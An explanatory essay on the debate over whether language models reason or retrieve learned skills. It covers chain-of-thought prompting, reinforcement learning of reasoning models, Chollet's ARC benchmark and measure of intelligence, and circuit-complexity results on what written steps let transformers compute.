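# Do language models reason or retrieve learned skills? The dispute over what counts as reasoning

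## Language models, chains of thought and the three questions in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. These models now solve competition mathematics, write software and answer graduate-level science questions. On hard problems, the leading ones write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, which their developers call reasoning. Some researchers think the word is wrong, or at least premature. They think a model picks up an enormous number of procedures in training and applies whichever one fits, without building new procedures from old ones. Others reply that working through steps to a conclusion is reasoning, whatever the system is made of.

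The dispute matters in practice because, if a model succeeds only on problems that resemble its training material, its record on those problems is a weak guide to how it will do on unfamiliar ones. Before the current kind of model existed, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* that a system relying mainly on memorization and pattern-matching should not be trusted on "out of distribution" tasks, meaning tasks too unlike the ones in its training data.

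### Next-token prediction and pretraining

A language model is built around a neural network, which consists of many layers of connected simple units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "Monday, Tuesday," a competent network assigns most of the probability to "Wednesday". The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The model produces essays, proofs and lists of intermediate steps by repeating this process.

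The weights start random. During pretraining, developers run the network over a vast collection of text and keep adjusting the weights so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. The network acquires whatever it needs for good predictions through these adjustments, without anyone writing rules of grammar or arithmetic into the program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, lists the training text of two open models from 2025 as 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2 and 27 trillion for MiMo-V2-Flash. With that much text, it is very hard to establish that a given problem, or a close copy of it, was absent.

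Pretraining alone produces a base model, which only continues text. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then ran on through the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which its developers made by training the same base model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The base model already had the fact, and the further training changed how the model delivered it. Much of the argument about reasoning is over whether base models also already have the ability to solve problems, and further training changes how they use it.

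### From prompting to reasoning models

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) showed that existing models did much better on multi-step problems if the prompt contained a few examples with the working written out. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. Instead of giving only the answer, 11, the example explained that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It incorrectly answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. The team named this written working a chain of thought. Earlier researchers, beginning with Ling and colleagues in 2017, had trained models to produce such steps, but here prompting was enough.

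On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, the examples with working raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9%. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then dropped the examples and instead added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on the same problems.

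No weights changed in either experiment, so the models already had whatever abilities they used. Writing out the steps might help because the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Once "23 − 20 = 3" is in the text, the network can read the 3 on its next pass instead of having to work it out and use it within a single pass. Another explanation fits the view that models retrieve learned skills. The training text contains many worked solutions, and a prompt in that style may simply elicit more of them.

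Reasoning models write a long chain of thought by default. Developers train them mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A program can check the answers by comparing the final number with the known solution in mathematics, or by running the code against tests in programming. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Lambert summarizes it as a short cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the weights to favor the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions.

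The first such model released to the public was o1, from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. OpenAI chose to show users only model-written summaries of the chains of thought.

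Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave a fuller account of the training. The team had a base model write 16 answers to each question. An answer earned one reward if its final result was correct and another if it put the working and the result in their assigned places. The team then scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all earn the same format reward, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. During training, accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to write "wait" partway through and recheck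 its work.

The accuracy reward depends only on a chain's final answer, so it does not directly reward steps for being true or relevant. The method also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Lambert notes that many developers therefore keep only questions that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. This may suggest that reinforcement learning makes rare successes reliable and adds little else. Lambert describes the process in roughly those terms, but he also reports that the gains carry over to questions, and to some whole domains, outside the training set.

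### A nine-day week

Suppose a week has nine days, numbered 1 to 9. What day comes 100 days after day 4? Eleven full weeks take up 99 days, which leaves one more, so the answer is day 5.

A skill is a procedure, such as adding numbers or translating a sentence, that a model can carry out on similar inputs. Retrieval means producing an answer from a stored fact, template or procedure that fits the prompt. Recombination, which many papers call composition, means joining known skills into a procedure that the model did not learn in training.

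A model might recall "day 5" because this puzzle was in its training text. It would then be retrieving a fact without calculating anything. Or it might retrieve a procedure, the usual template for weekday puzzles, which discards multiples of seven. Since 100 = 14 × 7 + 2, the template gives day 6, but it only seems to fit this puzzle. The model might also take the modular arithmetic behind the template, which is division with a remainder, and replace seven with nine. That gives day 5.

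Whether this adaptation counts as recombination depends on the training text. If that text contained many puzzles about cycles of different lengths, then "divide by the length of the cycle and keep the remainder" is itself a learned skill. Nine is another input to it, and a defender of retrieval can count the success as retrieval. If the model had been trained only on cycles of seven and twelve, each with its own method, the same working would be something new, though the text it produced could be identical.

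The answer alone shows even less about how the model reached it. A model could get day 5 by recalling it, by adapting the arithmetic, or by counting forward a hundred days, and a blind guess would be right one time in nine. A wrong procedure can also give the right day. If the question asks for 64 days after day 4, the seven-day template and the correct calculation both give day 5, because 64 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either seven or nine. A tester therefore has to pick numbers for which the two methods give different answers, such as 100, and make sure that the question is not in the training data.

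Language models do sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which a Google model had reached the correct answer, and found that in two it had done so by coincidence. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues changed a default rule in familiar tasks, such as the number base in arithmetic, as in the example of the nine-day week. The models did markedly worse, as one would expect if they were relying on the old template, though often still better than chance.

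Looking inside the network does not immediately show how it reaches an answer either. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models store the days of the week as points on a circle, and concluded from experiments on two models that they use the circle to work out questions such as which day falls two days after Monday. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced similar questions through a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February.

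That model answers weekday questions correctly 92% of the time when the offset is a week or less, but it fails at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. Its weekday answers don't reveal this failure, and its mistakes can be just as misleading. When it got a month question wrong, Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct sum from inside the network in 63% of their interventions. The model had often done the addition and then failed to convert the sum into a month. In a nine-day week, such a model could presumably still add 4 and 100, but to convert 104 into a day it would need something that ordinary calendars do not supply.

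### Three questions under one name

"Do language models reason?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question is whether models build procedures that nobody taught them. In the nine-day week example, did a model that says "day 5" build a procedure or retrieve one it had already learned? This is a factual question, but it is hard to answer because the answer depends on what the training data contained. It may also have no clear yes-or-no answer, since Mitchell cites the view of Wu and colleagues that memorization and reasoning can coexist on a continuum.

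A separate question is whether the written steps produce the answer. A chain of thought might read "100 = 11 × 9 + 1, so day 5" even though the network had already computed day 5 before generating any text. Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which a chain of thought reports what actually led to the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates the doubt with a riddle about something dark in the morning that gets ground and then drowned. A reasoning model's chain of thought lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and includes the unexplained claim that the pencil and the candle fit well. The model then gives the correct answer, the coffee bean, which that claim does not support.

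The dispute is also about what "reasoning" means. Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes it as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another. Mitchell sets a stricter standard, under which someone who can reason about addition can handle any sum and quickly learn to add in another number base. No experiment can show which definition is correct, but the choice of definition determines which experiments matter. Wei and colleagues used "reasoning" in their paper's title but left open whether the network was actually reasoning.

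These questions can have different answers for the same model. A model might assemble a new procedure within its layers but write steps unrelated to that procedure. Another might depend on every line it writes, even though each line follows a stock template. Two researchers could agree on every fact about the second model and still disagree on whether it reasons, because one requires linked steps and the other new procedures.

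The dispute continues because there is evidence of both failure and success. Quanta Magazine's examples of failure are the puzzles on which Apple's researchers saw reasoning models collapse, a Santa Fe Institute study in which models solved visual analogies through surface shortcuts, and an analysis of open models in which 30 to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answer. Its examples of success are gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the unit distance problem, a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who leans toward retrieval, does not dispute the successes. "We are in wondrous times," he told the magazine. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results wrong and attributed them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

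Much of this evidence does not conflict because it addresses different questions. Removing half of a model's written steps can leave its performance almost unchanged, which helps show whether the steps produce the answer but leaves open whether the model built anything new. A solved research problem is evidence about new procedures but reveals little about faithfulness. OpenAI's unit distance result reveals even less, because the company released only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold raw chains. Outside researchers who want to analyze the steps therefore have to use open models, which are usually smaller, while the most striking results tend to come from closed models.

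## The position that models retrieve learned skills and do not recombine them

The most developed case for retrieval comes from François Chollet, who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks. In 2024, while working at Google, he defended it against Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. Patel had picked a word problem from the GSM8K collection. In a class of 30 students, one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. How many are some other age? To get the answer, 11 students, a model has to work out three fractions of 30 and combine the results. Patel thought this was reasoning.

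Chollet replied that whether models reason depends on the definition. In a weak sense, reasoning means recognizing which memorized program template fits a puzzle, putting in the new numbers and running it. He accepted that as reasoning and agreed that language models do it. In a stronger sense, reasoning means assembling a new program from pieces of old ones when no template fits. Chollet thought that models could not do this and said they did only "program fetching".

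He illustrated the difference with the equation ax + b = c. Most people who can solve it learned at school to subtract b and then divide by a. Someone who knew only the four operations of arithmetic could work out the same method. Both would write the same two lines, but only the one who worked out the method would have reasoned in the stronger sense.

### A store of programs

According to Chollet, pretraining turns a network into a store of small programs, meaning procedures held in its weights. Training fits these procedures to examples much as one fits a curve to points, so they also work on inputs between the examples. A model can also blend neighboring programs a little. Chollet calls this interpolation and says it gives only "local generalization", or success on problems close to those in the training text.

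Chollet does not think that models merely repeat what they have read. He agreed with Patel that a network has limited room and must compress what it learns, so it builds new programs partly out of pieces it already has. But this happens during training, while the weights are still changing. In 2024 he denied that a model could put a new program together while answering. The weights are fixed by then, so in his view a model that meets an unfamiliar problem can only look for the closest program it has stored.

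One of his examples was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of three, A becomes D. Chollet said that models could solve the cipher for shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed with an arbitrary shift such as nine. A shift of nine is no more complex than a shift of three, so a model that had the general algorithm, or could assemble it, should solve both. The example is similar to the earlier one of the nine-day week. Chollet gave no figures, though, and a model might have the general algorithm but fail because it carries it out unreliably.

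Chollet put more weight on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles that he published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by Chollet and colleagues, explains that every puzzle has its own logic and requires only basic notions, such as objects and counting, which children acquire by about the age of four. The language models of 2024 did badly on ARC. Chollet argued that complexity was not the reason, because the solutions could be written as very short computer programs. He also did not think the models had trouble reading the grids, because models given further training on some of the puzzles did well on small variations of them. He concluded that the models did badly because the puzzles were unfamiliar.

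Patel objected that this standard was unfair. Children drill algebra for years, but nobody says that a child who can then solve any algebra problem has memorized algebra. Chollet accepted much of this. He said that a person who learns to add has memorized a program, and that school is mostly memorization. He also thought that people always mix retrieval and reasoning, even when proving a theorem. But he thought people can also handle situations their memory doesn't cover, and need to, because the world keeps changing and no amount of training can cover it in advance. Given these concessions, success at school mathematics is weak evidence for either side, and Chollet's case depends on problems that no memorized program fits.

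### Intelligence as the efficiency of learning skills

This argument relies on Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Skill here means how well a system does a task. Developers can increase it as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence.

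To make this exact, he takes the shortest program that would solve a task well enough and measures three quantities against its length:

- **Priors** are the share of that solution which the system already contains before it trains on the task.
- **Experience** is the share that it gains from relevant information in training, counting only what is new to it.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share still missing if one has the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. When the simplest solution to the practice problems also solves the test, the difficulty is zero.

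Leaving out some weights, each task then contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks one values more.

Suppose that systems A and B reach the same skill at a task, and that its generalization difficulty is 0.6 for both. A started with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.3, so its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. B started with priors of 0.3 and needed experience of 0.5, so its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.75. A is therefore twice as intelligent as B on this task by Chollet's measure, although an ordinary benchmark would show a tie.

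If a model's training text contained the task, or something very close to it, the model has almost nothing left to generalize, so its difficulty term and its score are both near zero, however well it performs. This is why Chollet could tell Patel that GPT-4 had more skills than earlier models but no greater ability to generalize. Irrelevant knowledge hardly affects the score. For example, knowing medieval history barely lowers a model's score on a grid puzzle.

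Nobody can calculate this number for a real language model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task, and developers rarely disclose all their training data. ARC is a practical substitute. Chollet offered the definition as a useful one, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it accounts for everything people mean by the word. The definition also fits the stronger sense of reasoning only loosely. A system might learn very inefficiently from trillions of tokens and still be able to recombine what it had learned. By this definition it would look unintelligent over its whole training, yet it would reason in the sense that Chollet cares about.

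### Other versions of the view

Subbarao Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval is looser than Chollet's store of programs. Chollet's account requires a stored procedure that fits the problem, while Kambhampati's requires only that the output come close to what such answers usually look like. A language model rebuilds an answer token by token from patterns in its training text, whereas a database returns only the records it holds. The model's answer can therefore resemble many documents and match none of them. A model asked for a plan may write something that looks like a plan but whose steps do not fit together. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that Kambhampati has doubted for years that the written steps of reasoning models are what they seem.

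The word "approximate" is the weak point in the claim that models do approximate retrieval. Almost any correct answer is close to something in trillions of tokens of training text, so the claim is testable only if someone says beforehand how close an answer must be to count as retrieved.

*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more moderate claim. Psychologists use "crystallized intelligence" for ability that rests on what a person has learned, and "fluid intelligence" for the ability to handle problems that learned knowledge and skills don't readily solve. The post treats the two as ends of a scale that runs from shallow rules of thumb, which work only in a narrow range of cases, to the ability to invent new tools and concepts for any problem. The author thinks language models are well toward the crystallized end for their level of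 skill, but rejects the idea that they are "just parrots". Two years earlier, the author had expected that a model with human-level scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, would be generally intelligent. Models then did very well on the SAT while staying mediocre at many other tasks.

The post also lists evidence against its position. Models have become much better at chess, although the number of chess games in their training data has probably not changed much since 2023. They also do better when they think for longer, whereas the gains should stop after a few tokens if they were only applying simple rules of thumb. On this version of the position, models gain skills and recombine them, but not extensively or well.

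A reader's comment under the post notes that GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, wrote roughly 40,000 to 60,000 tokens for each puzzle in the second edition of ARC, though people solve many of these puzzles almost at a glance. The commenter suspects some brute force, with the model trying a great many possibilities. Even if so, a program found by a long search can still be new. Chollet's 2019 formula does not count computation, and he mentions efficiency in computing, time and energy only as possible additions.

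Patel later moved partway toward the retrieval view. In a December 2025 essay, *Thoughts on AI progress*, he wrote that AI companies were paying for training environments where models practice particular kinds of work, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He described this as baking the skills in beforehand. People do not have to rehearse every piece of software they might use. Patel argued that this practice would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. If they were not, he argued, then artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human abilities, could not be close.

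This is evidence about how efficiently models learn, and only indirectly about whether they recombine skills. Employers train people who could have worked things out alone, because training is quicker. A company might train a skill into a model for the same reason, and the model could still combine that skill with others.

The psychologist Gary Marcus objects instead to the architecture of language models. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post, he grants that the models have rich internal representations but thinks they are the wrong kind. In his view, a network cannot combine ideas systematically without explicit symbols, variables and rules. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven claims that people make when they call a language model a "stochastic parrot", and argues that critics who lose the argument on one claim can move to another without saying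 so. The same can happen in the dispute over retrieval. Evidence that a model sometimes assembles a new procedure refutes Chollet's 2024 position, but not the crystallized-intelligence post, whose author already expects this to happen sometimes.

### Predictions and tests

If models mainly retrieve, their failures should depend more on how unfamiliar a problem is than on how hard it is. A model that only retrieved would fail even on short, easy problems of a new kind but might solve long ones that followed a familiar pattern, whereas a model that could recombine skills but often made mistakes would do worse as the number of steps grew. The failures of a model that retrieves should also be abrupt. In *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* (2026), Howard, an AI researcher, says that models only pretend to be intelligent, and that this makes no difference until they reach a point where the pretense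 stops working.

The view also implies uneven progress. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* predicts that models will improve much more in programming and mathematics, where companies can generate problems and check the answers automatically, than in other subjects. Uneven progress alone would be weak evidence for the view, since reinforcement learning would help most in the same subjects even if a model recombined its skills freely.

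Some of the post's proposed tests are more decisive. One is a chess variant in which controlling the center is bad, so a player who follows the usual advice loses. Another is to remove a principle from a model's knowledge and see whether the model can derive it again from what remains. The author admits that people also fall for traps and need time to adjust to new situations, so it is unclear how well a model would have to do to pass.

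Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new relative to its training data. He doubted that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. If one did, he said, AI would quite possibly be on track for AGI, provided that nobody had trained the model on material meant to anticipate the test. He worried that a developer could generate hundreds of millions of similar puzzles and cover the test set by sheer volume.

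That proviso is reasonable, but it can be applied too broadly. Patel brought up Google's Gemini 1.5, which had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers by using a grammar book and a dictionary supplied with the prompt. Chollet said he assumed the model had found the template it needed in its vast training data. It may have, but neither of them could check, and the same reply could be given to any success. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, another post by a skeptic, says that later success on its own examples will not count as evidence against its view, because developers may read about the failures and fix them. This is sensible for those examples, but it means that only new or secret problems can test the view, and that its holders have to say beforehand which problems they accept as new.

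### How Chollet changed his position

The result Chollet had doubted came about six months later, in December 2024, when a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC competition, published Chollet's analysis as *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He still described the older models as "memorize, fetch, apply". He wrote that to adapt to something new, a system needs a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a program for the task. In his view, language models had long lacked the ability to recombine functions, and OpenAI's "o" series of models had it.

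Chollet thought that o3 searches through many chains of thought and abandons the unpromising ones. Each chain is in effect a program in ordinary language that the model writes and carries out. He called this speculation, since OpenAI had not published how o3 works. If he was right, a chain of thought can itself be the newly assembled program, and o3 reasons in his stronger sense.

It is less clear whether o3 passed the test he had described to Patel. Its score of 87.5% was above his threshold, but OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. However, Chollet and his colleagues had made those puzzles public so that test-takers could learn the basic concepts. Training on a few hundred of them is very different from training on the mass-produced puzzles he had warned about, and he treated the result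 as a genuine breakthrough.

He also had two reservations about the method. First, nobody can run a program written in ordinary language and check its output directly, so another model has to evaluate it, and may do so badly on unfamiliar problems. Second, he believed the method depended on chains of thought written by people and labeled by experts. DeepSeek weakened the second point a month later by using rewards to train a base model to write long chains of thought.

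In January 2025 Chollet said that passing the first ARC test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning that the system has more than memorized skill, but reveals little about how intelligent the system is. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the remark on his blog.

Chollet's later statements emphasize the limits again. The abstract of his 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, says that large-scale pretraining has stopped improving true generalization, which leaves room for progress through reasoning models. In *ARC Prize 2025*, he and his colleagues concluded that even the leading reasoning systems perform well only on tasks their knowledge covers. In a March 2026 interview, Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that models have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time". He had described this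 ability as missing in 2024, so describing it as weak puts him close to the crystallized-intelligence post.

The interview was about ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions. Chollet said that models were lost in them because they had never played anything similar. That September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had worked out compact symbolic rules for the unfamiliar games and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Chollet's description no longer fits the best models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the kind he had long recommended, and added that nobody outside the company knows how robust the ability is. He may be right that symbolic models are necessary, but a language model built these while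 playing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only retrieve learned skills.

### What the view implies about the pace of AI progress

People who think models only retrieve learned skills usually expect AGI later than others do. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* contrasts Chollet with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that systems able to do the work of an AI researcher were strikingly plausible by 2027. He expected further scaling of current methods to produce them. If models cannot solve new kinds of problems, more data and computing power will give them more skills but will not enable them to do a researcher's work.

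Chollet expected scaling to remain useful. He told Patel that memorization could automate almost anything that stays the same, and that many jobs might be automated this way. But he did not think scaling led to general intelligence, and he called language models an "off-ramp" because they drew money and people away from other ideas. He thought OpenAI had set AGI back by perhaps five to ten years by starting the rush into language models and ending the open publication of leading research. More recently, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he has argued that the era of simply making models larger is over and that the field is moving toward systems that adapt to new problems.

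This position does not necessarily imply that AI progress will be slow. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* gives only about a 20% chance that weak fluid intelligence will seriously slow AI down. Companies can produce training data for whatever they care about most, including AI research. Models that are good at little beyond programming and running experiments could still help people find a method that learns more efficiently. The piece says this would probably happen fairly soon, and warns that safety techniques developed for today's models might not work on the resulting systems.

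## The position that working through written steps is reasoning

Chollet granted that language models reason in a weak sense but set that sense aside, while other researchers think it is the right one. The AI researcher Ross Taylor defines reasoning as "drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations", and Nathan Lambert defended this definition in Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025). The definition applies regardless of what the system is made of or where it learned to make the inferences. A model that reads a word problem, writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and uses the 3 to reach 9 has reasoned by this definition, even if it took the whole method from a template.

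Part of the disagreement is therefore about what the word "reasoning" means. But people who hold this view also make factual claims that would matter under any definition. They say that the written steps let a network compute things it otherwise could not, and that models learn to write such steps because the steps lead to correct answers.

### Reasoning that need not resemble ours

Lambert argues that a useful definition of reasoning should also cover whatever machines end up doing, even if it differs from what people do. He compares human reasoning to the flapping wings of birds, which early inventors copied, although the airplanes that succeeded looked quite different. He adds that very little is known about how the brain produces reasoning or how a trained network works, even though people know how their own reasoning feels and developers know how they trained the model. If he is right,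 critics who demand the right internal mechanism are asking for something that nobody can yet describe even in people.

The analogy is weaker in one respect, because there is no agreed test for reasoning, whereas anyone can see whether an airplane is in the air. Lambert's own test is whether models use the written steps to solve real tasks. He concedes that a tiny program could print text that looks like a chain of thought, so the text proves nothing by itself. His position would lose its support if models did equally well with the steps removed or scrambled.

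Lambert also argues that success on small, contained problems can show that an ability exists, but failures cannot show that it is absent. Students bluff their way through exam questions and give up early on hard ones, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason. He is right that success can show an ability exists, but that ability may not extend to the unfamiliar problems that Chollet cares about.

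Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further, saying that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Quanta Magazine had asked him whether the company's proof on the unit distance problem relied on anything outside the model's own chain of thought, such as Lean, a program that checks proofs. He noted that people do not use Lean when they reason. Lambert's position does not depend on this resemblance to human reasoning, which outsiders cannot check without the raw chain of thought. The philosopher David Chalmers is more cautious in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He thinks these models do something at least analogous to a person thinking out loud, because the steps they produce feed back into the reasoning.

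A humanlike tone in a model's written steps is poor evidence that it reasons like a person. The DeepSeek team gave its final model, DeepSeek-R1, examples of chains of thought that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational first person, because users find that style more engaging. The team warned that the resulting vivid style mainly reflected its own engineering and did not show humanlike intelligence.

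Subbarao Kambhampati starts from a premise that Bubeck would probably accept, that a reasoning model is a language model with more training and "no extra magic". He concludes that the steps make the right text more likely to come next, like words a person mumbles to jog their memory, and that their meaning hardly matters. The strongest reply, from the theory of computation, is that the steps carry intermediate results forward.

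### What a network can compute before it writes anything

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token in the text. Each layer first gathers information from other tokens, an operation called attention, and then runs a small calculation on each token separately. It can process all the tokens of a prompt at once. A prompt of ten thousand tokens therefore gets much more computation than a prompt of ten, but the computation is no deeper. In a model with 60 layers, information passes through all 60 in both cases before the first token of the answer appears.

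Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

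William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of digits the network uses to store each number grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, which is about enough to record a position in the text. TC⁰ includes the multiplication and division of long numbers, but it probably excludes many problems in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

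The word "probably" is necessary because of an unproved conjecture. The class NC¹ allows a circuit's depth to grow slowly, with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, and many results on transformers assume this conjecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an August 2026 survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, reports that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

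### What written tokens add

Each token the model writes enters the next pass at the first layer, so a result from the last layer can go through every layer again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a calculation up to 60,000 layers deep.

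Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. For each gate, the network looks up the inputs in the prompt or among the tokens it has already written, works out the output and writes it as one token. The network needs only a fixed number of digits of precision, though the theorem allows a different network for each length of input.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape one cell at a time. For each step, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol on the current cell, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's position, then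 looks back for the last token written when the machine was at that position. The chain of thought serves as the machine's memory, so the transformer never has to hold the whole tape.

How much this adds depends on the length of the chain. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, so that a 1,000-token prompt gets about ten, the gain is small at best. Li and colleagues explain that there are so few possible chains of that length that a shallow circuit could try them all at once. A chain about as long as the prompt is enough to run any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads each symbol. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of the prompt's length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed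 power of the input's length. They include solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a route connects two points in a network.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction idealizes real models. Attention spreads evenly over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, each position attends only to the positions before it, and the step that rescales the numbers between layers is slightly more flexible than usual. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain may be as long as necessary, so that result doesn't depend on the idealized attention. The chain's length is a more practical obstacle. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably unworkable, since squaring the length of a 10,000-token prompt already gives 100 million tokens.

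Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied the same ideas to arithmetic expressions with brackets, keeping the numbers small by taking remainders after division by a fixed prime. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the answer immediately for expressions of every length, unless its width grows faster than any fixed power of the length. A transformer with five layers and a fixed width can do so if it writes out the steps. It rewrites the expression line by line, carrying out one operation each time and copying the rest, much as a pupil would. The transformer without written steps fails because some operations need the results of others, not because of the total amount of arithmetic.

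### Five cups and a long list of swaps

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone calls out pairs of positions to swap. After each swap, one can write down the new order:

| Positions swapped | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 and 5 | C E B A D |

Each line depends only on the line above it and on one swap. A model would write 1,000 lines for a list of 1,000 swaps, and the last line would take no more layers to compute than the first.

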